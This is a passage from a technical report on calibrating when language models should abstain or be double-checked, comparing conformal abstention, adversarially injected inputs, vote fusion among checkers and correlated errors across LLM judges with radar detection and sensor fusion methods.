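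*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that learns a threshold only from ratings of the answers the model gives. ExAUL assigns a probability to each of 1,000 possible thresholds and draws one for every question. It then shifts probability away from thresholds with high penalties. With a 10% target for selective risk, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, about 0.1 for an abstention and about 1 for a wrong answer.

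One rating provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.7 is wrong, the system would have given the same wrong answer at any threshold up to 0.7. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained at any threshold above the answer's score, but the loss at lower thresholds remains unknown. ExAUL compensates by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which gives more weight to outcomes it rarely observes.

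Lee and colleagues prove that selective risk approaches the target or falls below it, but their bound is loose. With 30,000 questions, a 50% answer rate and a 10% target, it guarantees only that selective risk is at most about 24%, with 95% confidence.

The measured risks were much lower. In streams of 60,000 questions with the same target, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and the rest from TriviaQA, and 13.8% when the shares were reversed. Across the experiments, the selective risk was 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, so a user who asked the harder kind of question faced about twice the permitted risk. Separate thresholds for the two kinds might correct this, but each would be based on fewer ratings.

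These ratings came from a smaller model that could see the reference answers. It agreed with human markers on about 92% of some 4,300 answers. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer, so a thumbs-up may only mean that the answer sounded plausible. Confident errors are the errors most likely to get a thumbs-up, which would then loosen the threshold.

### Jamming and planted questions

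An enemy can jam a CFAR radar by filling its reference cells with noise, which makes the radar raise its threshold and miss weak targets. In the ExAUL experiments, a simulated adversary had a similar effect by asking only hard questions at first, which led ExAUL to abstain often. Selective risk stayed below the 20% target, but ordinary users sharing the same threshold would have lost many correct answers.

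Later, the adversary mixed in questions that drew confident wrong answers, which are more like false echoes. ExAUL still kept selective risk below the target. Dishonest ratings are a separate danger because attackers can give wrong answers good ratings, which can keep the recorded risk below 20% while the true risk is higher.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, calculate how well any learner can do when an adversary plants some of its inputs. Ordinary inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and the adversary may add as many others as it likes. For each input, the learner predicts a yes-or-no label or abstains, without knowing whether the input was planted. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

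The learner tracks every rule that fits the labels seen so far. For each new input, it checks how much uncertainty would remain if the label were yes and if it were no. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of the current uncertainty.

If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over T inputs it makes at most

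d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

mistakes and, on average, at most 2T/β needless abstentions. The learner chooses β. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the possible rules are: it is the largest number of inputs to which they can assign every combination of labels. With d = 10, a million inputs and β equal to T, the limits are about 480 mistakes and two needless abstentions.

A learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution and balances mistakes against needless abstentions makes on the order of √(dT) of each, or about 3,000 in this example, if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do fundamentally better for every set of rules with the same VC dimension. Cutting mistakes tenfold then requires about ten times as many needless abstentions. Hiding the labels of inputs on which the learner abstains leaves this trade-off essentially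 unchanged.

A record of ordinary questions from before an attack could therefore be useful, even if nobody has marked the answers right or wrong. Radar engineers benefit similarly from knowing the normal clutter at a site. But the proofs assume that the labels are truthful and that one of the rules the learner considers labels every input correctly. No known rule predicts exactly when a language model will be right, so the numbers don't apply directly to a chatbot.

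### Working without fresh labels

The methods for abstention and prediction sets rely on different assumptions after launch:

| Method | Reference cells | Source of labels | Assumption after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-CRC | Questions from the same group | Operator, before launch | Each group's questions and answers keep the same distribution |
| Lin and colleagues | Old questions, weighted by similarity | Operator, before launch | Any given question is as likely to get a right answer as before |
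| MAXTHR | The same questions under each setting | Operator, before launch | The current setting is one of those tested |
| SHIFT-JEV | Familiar tasks and practice tasks | Operator, before launch and after shifts | New inputs are no harder to judge than the practice tasks |
| Gibbs and Candès | Recent outcomes | Whoever checks them, continually | The labels are correct |
| ExAUL | Recently answered questions | Users, continually | The ratings are correct |

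The first four can run without fresh labels, but they protect only against changes that the operator anticipated. The case for MAXTHR is clearest, because an operator can list the possible settings and rerun the marked questions under each. Group thresholds are reasonable when the mix of subjects changes but the model does not. None of the four can detect from unlabelled scores that the model has become more confident in its wrong answers within a familiar group.

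Marking a small random sample of answers can reveal that change. Suppose an operator marks 100 of the answers the model gave each week and investigates when ten or more are wrong. If selective risk is 5%, this check gives a false warning in about 3% of weeks. If selective risk doubles to 10%, the check detects the increase in about 55% of weeks, so the operator would usually notice within two or three weeks.

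## Combining several detectors whose errors are independent

An adaptive threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the score it is applied to. Several detectors together can do better than any one of them. Radar networks combine reports from receivers in different places, and software can similarly combine reports from several checkers that examine the same draft answer. A checker might be a second language model, a web search or a confidence score with its own threshold. The gain depends on how the software combines the reports and on whether the checkers' errors are independent.

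### Measurements or votes

The receivers in a network report to a central computer, the fusion centre, which applies a fusion rule to reach one decision. They can send their raw measurements or only a yes or no. Sending only a yes or no loses information but needs much less bandwidth. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) also lists lower cost and greater reliability among the advantages of processing data at each receiver.

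*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) calculates the loss from combining yes-or-no decisions instead of raw readings, using four sensors whose readings follow bell curves. Each sensor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the fusion centre declares a target when at least two sensors report one, it detects 99.95% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If it adds up the four raw readings instead, it can detect 99.98% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

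As a compromise, each sensor can send the fusion centre one extra bit indicating whether its reading was far from the threshold. Thomopoulos and colleagues report 99.98% detection and 0.13% false alarms for this system, almost as good as raw readings, but these figures can't both be right. Two sensors report a target and two report noise, all with readings far from the threshold, for 0.28% of targets. The system would have to count this split as a detection to reach 99.98%, but noise alone produces the same split about 0.3% of the time, so the false-alarm rate would be at least that high. Recalculating from their bell curves gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% at 99.95% detection. The extra bit removes about two-thirds of the false alarms, while raw readings remove more than nine-tenths at the same detection rate.

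Turning confidence scores into yes-or-no votes loses information in the same way. With a threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.61 and 0.99 both become a yes.

### Counting votes

The simplest fusion rule gives the answer if at least k of n checkers approve it. If each checker says yes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least k approvals is

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i), summed over i from k to n

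Setting p to the checkers' detection rate gives the panel's detection rate, and likewise for the false-alarm rate. Both results require the votes to be independent among right answers and, separately, among wrong ones. Across all answers, the votes will still tend to agree because good checkers approve the same right answers.

Suppose three checkers each approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The last column assumes 80% of the draft answers are right.

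| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7% |
| Any one of three | 0.999 | 0.271 | 6.4% |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.03% |

Two-of-three voting improves both rates. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates wrong answers but withholds more than a quarter of the right ones. The best k, the number of votes required, depends on how serious each kind of error is and on the base rate, as does the best threshold on a score.

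Adding only one identical checker helps less. One checker alone has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. With two, these rates become 0.81 and 0.01 if both must approve, or 0.99 and 0.19 if one approval is enough. Settling disagreements with a coin toss returns them to 0.9 and 0.1. Thomopoulos and colleagues prove that when combining yes-or-no votes from identical sensors at fixed thresholds, at least three sensors are needed to raise the detection rate without raising the false-alarm rate.

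Radar trackers apply a counting rule to repeated scans by the same radar. They typically confirm a new target only after several detections, such as three in the last five scans, each close to where a moving object should be by then. Suppose the radar detects an aircraft on 70% of scans, and noise produces a false detection in the right place on 1%. Three-of-five confirmation then gives a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, but it takes several scans. The rule filters out receiver noise, which is different on each scan, but not a building that returns the same echo every time.

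### Weighing votes

Counting treats all checkers as equally reliable. Chair and Varshney derived the best rule for unequal ones in 1986, starting from the likelihood ratio. A yes from checker i is P_D,i/P_FA,i times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. For a no, the ratio is (1 − P_D,i)/(1 − P_FA,i). With independent votes, the likelihood ratio of the whole set of votes is the product of these ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

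each yes adds ln(P_D,i / P_FA,i)

each no adds ln((1 − P_D,i) / (1 − P_FA,i))

The system answers if the sum exceeds a threshold. Under the Bayes rule, that threshold is ln((1 − b)/b · C/B), where b is the base rate, C is the penalty for a wrong answer and B is the benefit of a right one.

Suppose a good checker approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, while two poor checkers each approve 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The good checker's vote adds or subtracts ln 19, or 2.94, and each poor checker's vote adds or subtracts 0.41. If the good checker approves an answer and both poor ones reject it, the sum is 2.94 − 0.81 = 2.13. If half of all answers are right and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 0, so the system gives the answer even though two of the three checkers rejected it.

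A majority vote would have withheld the answer. Majority voting with these three checkers has a detection rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, much worse than the good checker alone. The poor checkers can still be useful when errors are especially harmful. If 40% of answers are right and a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 2.71. A yes from the good checker is then enough only if at least one poor checker also gives a yes.

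A checker's yes and no can also carry different weights. If a database lookup confirms half of right answers but only 1% of wrong ones, its yes adds 3.91. Its no subtracts only 0.68, because the database often lacks the relevant fact. If a checker approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, its yes and no both add zero.

*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges the sum so that only the yes votes remain on one side, each with the weight

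ln(P_D,i · (1 − P_FA,i) / (P_FA,i · (1 − P_D,i)))

If all checkers are equally good, these weights are equal and the rule reduces to counting.

### Measuring the checkers

The rule requires each sensor's error rates, the prior probabilities and the costs, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out. To measure the error rates, a language model's operator has to run every checker on answers marked right and answers marked wrong, and repeat this when the model or its users change.

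Small samples can produce absurd weights. If a checker rejects all 50 wrong answers in a test, its measured false-alarm rate is zero, so its "yes" gets infinite weight and could outweigh any number of other checkers. But the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 5.8%. Using that bound with a detection rate of 90% limits the weight to 2.74.

Errors in reading the votes matter too. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) shows how to allow for a radio link that flips a share e of the votes at random. A sensor's effective false-alarm rate becomes e + (1 − 2e) · P_FA, and the same formula applies to its detection rate. Software that misread 5% of a checker's verdicts would have the same effect. If the checker had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, its effective rates would be 86% and 5.9%, and the weight of a yes would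 fall from 4.5 to 2.7.

Some radar researchers estimate detectors' error rates without labels. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* does this by counting how often each detector disagrees with the combined decision of all the others. With language models, this method would give more weight to checkers that make the same mistakes. The weights also assume that the detectors' errors are independent. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives a more general rule for correlated votes, which matches Chair and Varshney's rule when all the correlations are zero.

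### Several scores for one answer

Confidence scores contain more information than votes, but they use different scales, so whichever score varies most dominates the sum. A rise in one score can also cancel out a fall in another.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second problem with two independent scores that follow standard bell curves in normal cases. Suppose one score rises by 2 in problem cases and the other falls by 2. Their sum has the same distribution as before, so a test on it with a 5% false-alarm rate detects only 5% of the problems. Testing the scores separately, with the 5% divided between them, detects about 52%. If both scores rise by 2, the sum does better, detecting 88% compared with 78%. Without examples of the problem cases, nobody can know which situation applies.

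They proposed a procedure that combines any number of scores and needs only normal cases for calibration. They tested it on image classifiers, using it to flag pictures unlike the training data. At a 10% false-alarm rate on one type of network, a combination of 11 scores detected 97% to 98% of unfamiliar pictures from four sources. The best of three existing methods detected 92% to 96%, and the worst detected 73% to 81%.

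### From image classifiers to language models

Li and colleagues, including two of the researchers who developed that procedure, adapted it to detect hallucinations. In their paper, a false alarm is a correct answer that the detector flags, which this report calls a miss. Their detection power is the share of wrongly answered questions that the detector flags. Their scores are also reversed, so higher values mean more suspicion.

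The method works like this:

1. Collect calibration questions that the model answers correctly, normally 1,000 of them.
2. Sample 20 answers to each and compute K different scores. These include versions of semantic entropy, lexical similarity and a measure of how closely the answers' meanings are connected.
3. Compute the same scores for a new question. Convert each into a conformal p-value as before, but by ranking it among the scores of these correctly answered questions.
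4. Sort the K p-values from lowest to highest.
5. Flag the question if, for any rank j, the jth p-value is no higher than

α · j / (K · (1 + ε) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

Here α is the share of correctly answered questions that the detector may flag, and ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set.

Converting the scores to p-values puts them on a common scale, because a p-value of 0.01 means the same for every score. The last step needs strict limits because every extra score is another chance to flag a correct answer. With seven independent scores and a limit of 10% for each, the detector would flag 52% of correctly answered questions.

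These seven scores aren't independent, since they all come from the same 20 answers. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.59 for seven scores, is a correction that Benjamini and Yekutieli published in 2001. It keeps the total within α however the scores depend on one another. Here is an example with seven scores, α at 10% and ε at 0:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.0055 |
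| 2 | 0.019 | 0.0110 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0165 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0220 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.0275 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.0331 |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.0386 |

The fifth p-value is within its limit, so the detector flags the question. No single score was extreme, but five were fairly suspicious. A simpler rule that flags any question with a p-value of 0.014 (α divided by seven) or less would not have flagged this one. Li and colleagues' limits are stricter than the simpler rule's for the first two ranks, so they catch additional questions only when at least three p-values are low.

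### What the combination achieved

Li and colleagues' method had an average AUC of 89.4% across all their combinations of models and datasets, using two ways of marking the answers. This compares with 87.5% for the best single score and 87.2% for both majority voting and simple averaging.

On HaluEval with Llama-2-13B, the method flagged 75.7% of the wrongly answered questions at a 10% false-alarm rate, as the paper defines it, compared with 71.8% for the best single score. A system that kept 90% of the right answers would therefore let through 24% of the wrong ones instead of 28%. Simple averaging did about as well here, flagging 75.5%. In the main comparison of four models on three datasets, the method had the highest detection power in all 12 combinations, but its lead over the best single score ranged from 0.01 to 5.6 percentage points.

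The combination did much worse when some of its scores were bad. On GSM8K's math problems, it flagged 44% of the questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong, while lexical similarity alone flagged 64%. For the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on CoQA's conversational questions, it flagged 41% of the wrong answers, compared with 58% for lexical similarity. Some versions of semantic entropy ranked Qwen3-4B's answers worse than chance, as described earlier, and the method could not detect this because its calibration set contains no wrong answers.

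Chair and Varshney's rule uses each detector's error rates on both right and wrong answers, so it would give a useless detector zero weight and count a yes from a worse-than-chance detector as evidence against the answer. Li and colleagues' method, as published, limits only how many right answers the system withholds, and a detector with worthless scores could meet that limit while letting through nearly every wrong answer. An operator with answers marked as wrong could use them to drop the bad scores before applying the method. The operator could also reverse the method by calibrating on wrong answers and giving an answer only when its scores would be unusually good for a wrong answer. This would limit the share of wrong answers that the system gives, as in FactTest.

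### The guarantee on unfamiliar questions

The false-alarm guarantee that Li and colleagues give relies on a theorem from Magesh and colleagues. The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it does assume that new correctly answered questions follow the same distribution as the calibration questions. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that their method works without assumptions about the distribution of users' questions, and that the variety of the calibration set mainly affects detection power while the guarantee remains valid.

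Suppose a score follows a standard bell curve on the calibration questions, and a threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of them. In a new subject, the model's right answers might vary more in wording, which could raise their average score by 1. The same threshold would flag 39% of the right answers. Combining seven scores would not prevent this if the change affects most of them.

To imitate an unknown mix of questions, Li and colleagues pooled correctly answered questions from CoQA and TriviaQA and drew 3,000 for calibration. AUC on the two datasets changed by between −0.21 and +0.27 percentage points, and detection power changed by at most 1.8 points. But the test questions came from the same two datasets, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar questions.

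These measures also can't show whether the guarantee held. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and the researchers reported detection power at a false-alarm rate fixed at 10%. With a threshold set in advance on the pooled questions, the detector might have flagged 5% of the right answers on one dataset and 15% on the other without changing either measure much.

Another difficulty is the size of the calibration set. By the formula in Magesh and colleagues, seven scores, a 10% limit and 95% confidence require about 5,400 correctly answered questions if ε is 1. Llama-2-13B met the standard for a correct answer on only 27% of TriviaQA questions, so an operator would have to mark about 20,000 answers to get that many correct ones. A larger ε reduces the number required, but the detector then flags fewer wrong answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have too few questions to meet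 the theoretical requirement, but argue from their results that very large sets aren't necessary in practice. Those results support the claim for separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could test the guarantee itself by setting the threshold on CoQA alone and counting how many right answers it flags on TriviaQA.

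## Combining models and sources that make the same mistakes

The two-of-three vote in the previous section cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2.8% only because the three checkers' errors were independent. If all three learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, they will probably all approve it, and even requiring a unanimous vote will not catch it.

### The effective number of votes

Let r be the correlation between two checkers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If each checker approves 10% of wrong answers, both will approve 1% of them when r is 0 and 4.6% when r is 0.4.

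If a single vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance

(v/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.25, five checkers are worth 2.5 independent ones, nine are worth 3, and 21 are worth 3.5. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 4 here, so even a thousand checkers would carry less information than four independent ones. The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from ten people on one street than from ten people across the country.

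The formula describes the spread of an average, so it doesn't directly give the error rates of a voting rule. Those depend on how the errors overlap. In one simple pattern, the checkers all give the same verdict on a share r of the wrong answers and vote independently on the rest. If each checker approves 10% of wrong answers, the panel's false-alarm rates are:

| Rule | Independent errors | r = 0.4 |
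|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 4.1% |

With shared errors, the rate can't fall below 4%, however many checkers the operator adds.

### Fusing correlated sensors

Radar networks have the same problem, because one rainstorm can raise the readings of several receivers at once. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives the best rule for combining correlated yes-or-no votes. The rule corrects Chair and Varshney's weights using the correlations among every pair of sensors, every group of three, and so on, with separate values for cells with and without a target. Three sensors have four such correlations in each case, and nine have 502.

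Engineers generally don't have these statistics in advance, as Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas*. Their method uses copulas, functions that link the sensors' separate distributions into a joint one. For nine sensors, it builds the joint distribution from 36 pairwise links, many of which are conditional on other sensors. That is more manageable than 502 correlations, but the engineer still has to estimate the links from data.

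When robotics engineers can't measure how correlated the errors in their estimates are, they use a cautious method called covariance intersection. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates of the same quantity, each with a variance of 1. Their average has a variance of (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between their errors, so the variance is 0.5 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Covariance intersection reports 1 in either case. It never overstates its precision, but it reports twice the true variance when the errors are independent.

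Operators can be equally cautious with checkers. If an operator knows only that each of three checkers approves 10% of wrong answers, then all three could approve the same wrong answer up to 10% of the time. A two-of-three vote could approve up to 15% of wrong answers, which happens when every wrong answer that any checker approves is approved by exactly two. Without information about the overlap, a majority vote could therefore be worse than a single checker.

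### Nine models and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel carried

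9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18

effective votes. With that correlation, the ceiling for a panel of any size is about 2.6. The first five models already provided 1.96.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if models with the same error rates had made their errors independently. On three other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

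Using models from different companies didn't prevent shared mistakes. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped, and no stable method of combining the votes closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

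Still, comparing the panel with the best model understates the panel's value, because an operator needs graded answers to find out which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so an operator who picked one at random would expect to score 4.5 points below the panel.

The 94% figure is less reliable than the others. It comes from a simulation in which the models vote independently within each of three levels of difficulty, but difficulty varies a lot within a level. If a sentence pair misleads almost everyone, independent votes on it would mostly be wrong too. Using ten levels instead of three raised the share of the gap explained by difficulty from 6.8% to 13.5%, and finer levels might explain more. The operator has the same problem whatever the cause, because the panel misses any pair that misleads all nine models.

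The labels are another weakness. The right answer is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and at least 80% of them agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On the others, some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But the errors also overlap heavily where the answers are clearer. The effective number of votes was only 2.67 on the 179 high-agreement pairs, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two responses and the answers are fixed.

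Kohli also estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on ten labels per item. The comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer.

The most useful result for abstention is that unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often than they would be if the models erred independently. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, whereas independence would imply more than 99.9%. A system that answered only when the panel was unanimous would have a selective risk of 9.1%. It would give 290 of the panel's 720 right verdicts, a detection rate of 40%, and 29 of the 280 wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Unanimity is still evidence that a verdict is right, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where the models disagreed, but it does not make the verdict nearly certain.

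### Agreement on the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

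Models should be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. The more worrying result is that pairs of accurate models agreed on their errors more often than pairs of weak ones, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and designs. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

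Shared errors also get into calibration sets. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the marker, because it counted the wrong answers they shared as correct. In a calibration set, this makes the threshold too low, as does the lenient marking described earlier.

Voting did even worse on law questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, lower than each of the four best models. The models averaged about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy would have been right on roughly 98% of the questions.

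Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure overstates the overlap if it includes questions that only one model missed, since those automatically count as full agreement. Some of the vote's poor result comes from giving the weakest models, which scored 58%, the same weight as the strongest. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, a model with the right answer had usually been outvoted.

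The hardest questions suggest why the models make the same mistakes. Some were about a document missing from the prompt, and at least one was about a court ruling made after the models were trained. For others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models chose a more specific option. Adding another model with the same gaps would not have helped on these questions.

### Repeated answers and repeated pulses

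Asking one model the same question many times resembles a standard radar technique, in which the radar sends a series of pulses at a target and adds up the echoes. If the echoes are in step, adding N of them multiplies the target's power by N² but the noise power only by N, because the noise is different each time and partly cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves N-fold. In an example from *Newtonalized Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Linear Frequency Modulated Pulse Frequency Agile Radar* (2021), 64 pulses improve it by about 18 dB.

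Adding up echoes from several pulses works for receiver noise but much less well for clutter. A wave that sends back a strong echo is still there when the next pulse arrives, so its echo adds up along with the target's. *A Quantitative Analysis of Sea Clutter Decorrelation with Frequency Agility* (Beasley and Ward, 1968) describes how this correlation between pulses limits simple ship-detecting radars. If the clutter in 64 pulses had a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the pulses would be equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones.

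Radar engineers can break the correlation by changing the frequency between pulses, because reflections from the many small surfaces of a wave combine differently at each frequency. *Correlated Non-Coherent Radar Detection for Gamma-Fluctuating Targets in Compound Clutter* (2021) says engineers may be able to treat this part of the clutter as completely uncorrelated if the frequencies are far enough apart. Waiting would also work, but Nathanson notes that a target's echoes can stay correlated for hundreds of milliseconds, while the radar has only a few milliseconds to decide.

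A language model's answers contain both kinds of error. Some of the variation between answers is sampling noise, which averages out. A misconception is more like clutter, since it affects every answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two parts separately. They used 2.51 million answers from fifteen open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up easily. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1.

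They split each error into the model's overall bias, its average error on that problem, and the remainder, which changes from one answer to the next. For the mean of N answers, the expected squared error is

μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the overall bias, A the variance of the average errors between problems, and B the variance of the remainder. More answers reduce only the last term. For the typical model, A made up 90.6% of the variance, so 30 answers were worth 1.1.

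Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each problem, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The errors left after subtracting the bias on each problem were almost uncorrelated, as receiver noise is, so averaging reduced them as expected. However, they made up very little of the total error.

The nearest equivalents of changing the radar's frequency had little effect. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers more than four times as spread out, but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most. The higher temperature added noise, which averaging removed, but did not correct the misconceptions. Using different models helped more. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used a single model, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team that used only the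 most accurate model.

The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models might behave differently. Averaging helps more when a model's answers vary widely. Averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7% on a small set of questions about counting objects in containers.

Despite these results, repeated sampling can still help decide when a model should abstain, because disagreement between samples is a sign of doubt. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, as Phillips and colleagues found when Qwen gave the same false answer ten times.

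Letting the models discuss their answers can make their agreement even weaker evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the equivalent mistake in robotics, where two robots take turns sending each other their estimates and treat each message as new evidence. If both start with a variance of 1, the second robot would calculate a variance of 0.2 after three messages, although the true figure is 0.52 and can't go below 0.5 without a new measurement.

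Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Disagreement fell by 93%, but the average errors on each problem barely changed. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five revised answers were exactly the same number on half or more of the problems. A system that uses agreement as its confidence score should therefore measure agreement before the models see one another's answers.

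### Checking against documents

Documents found by search can share errors, just as models can. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several ways for measurements to become correlated, and each has a counterpart in a set of search results. Two measurements may depend on the same map, as two articles may depend on the same press release. One measurement may already include the other, as an encyclopedia entry may include a claim from a newspaper. A page written with a language model may repeat the error that the search is meant to catch.

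Suppose half of all drafts are right, and a web page supports 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. One supporting page raises the probability that a draft is right to 80%. Three supporting pages raise it to 98.5% if they are independent, but it stays at 80% if two of them copied the third. The 91% threshold from earlier applies when an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. With that threshold, the system should answer if the pages are independent and abstain if two are copies. If the operator can't tell whether they are independent, the cautious choice is to count the three pages as one, much as covariance intersection does.

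The experiments on correlated models don't give a value of r for search results, where it presumably varies a great deal. Three court registers may be close to independent, while twenty news sites may carry the same agency report. Software could use matching wording, shared citations and publication dates to group pages with a common origin, then give each group one vote.

Even a check against a reliable document can fail, because a model has to read the document. If a model misunderstands a legal term when it drafts an answer, it may misunderstand the same term when it compares the draft with the statute. A second model may do the same, because models often share errors. In Sinha's tests, software that only compares meanings showed a related weakness, as it could not reject ChatGPT's errors without also rejecting the right answers.

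Documents can still supply facts that every model lacks, such as the recent ruling in the Colombian test. Manrique and colleagues tested all their models without internet access, so their results don't show how much a search would have helped. They cite an earlier American study in which two commercial legal research tools that retrieved documents were wrong 17% to 33% of the time.

### Where combining models helps

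In some tests, combining models beats the best single model. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. The panel had only 2.5 to 3.6 effective votes, but on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, a plain majority vote was right on 85.7% of the questions, compared with 82.9% for the best model.

Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, so their shared errors could swing the vote. Bugaud's first remedy reduces each family to one answer, then holds a vote between families. On the 1.5% to 6.5% of questions where the best model was right and the ordinary weighted vote was wrong, this recovered 18% to 26% of the points. The ordinary vote scores zero on those questions by definition, so any change could only help. Over all questions, family voting did slightly better than the ordinary weighted vote on one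 set and slightly worse on the other two, because it gave weak families as much influence as larger, better ones.

A milder correction divides each model's weight by its family's size to the power of 0.4. Five related models then count as 2.6 votes, rather than five with no correction or one with a full correction. Combining this with extra weight for families that contain a strong model improved accuracy on all three sets, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

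A trained classifier did better. It looks at how many models and model families support each candidate answer and how accurate they are, and it can choose an answer that most models rejected. It beat the best single model by 1.1 to 3.6 points, but it took thousands of labelled questions to learn when to trust the minority.

Another approach is to examine the models' reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges several models' reasoning into a tree and finds the steps where it branches. Another model then compares the evidence for each branch. With small models, this method was right about 3 percentage points more often than a majority vote. Simply asking a model to judge the answers did no better than voting. The method can't help when every model makes the same mistake, because no branch then leads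 to the right answer.

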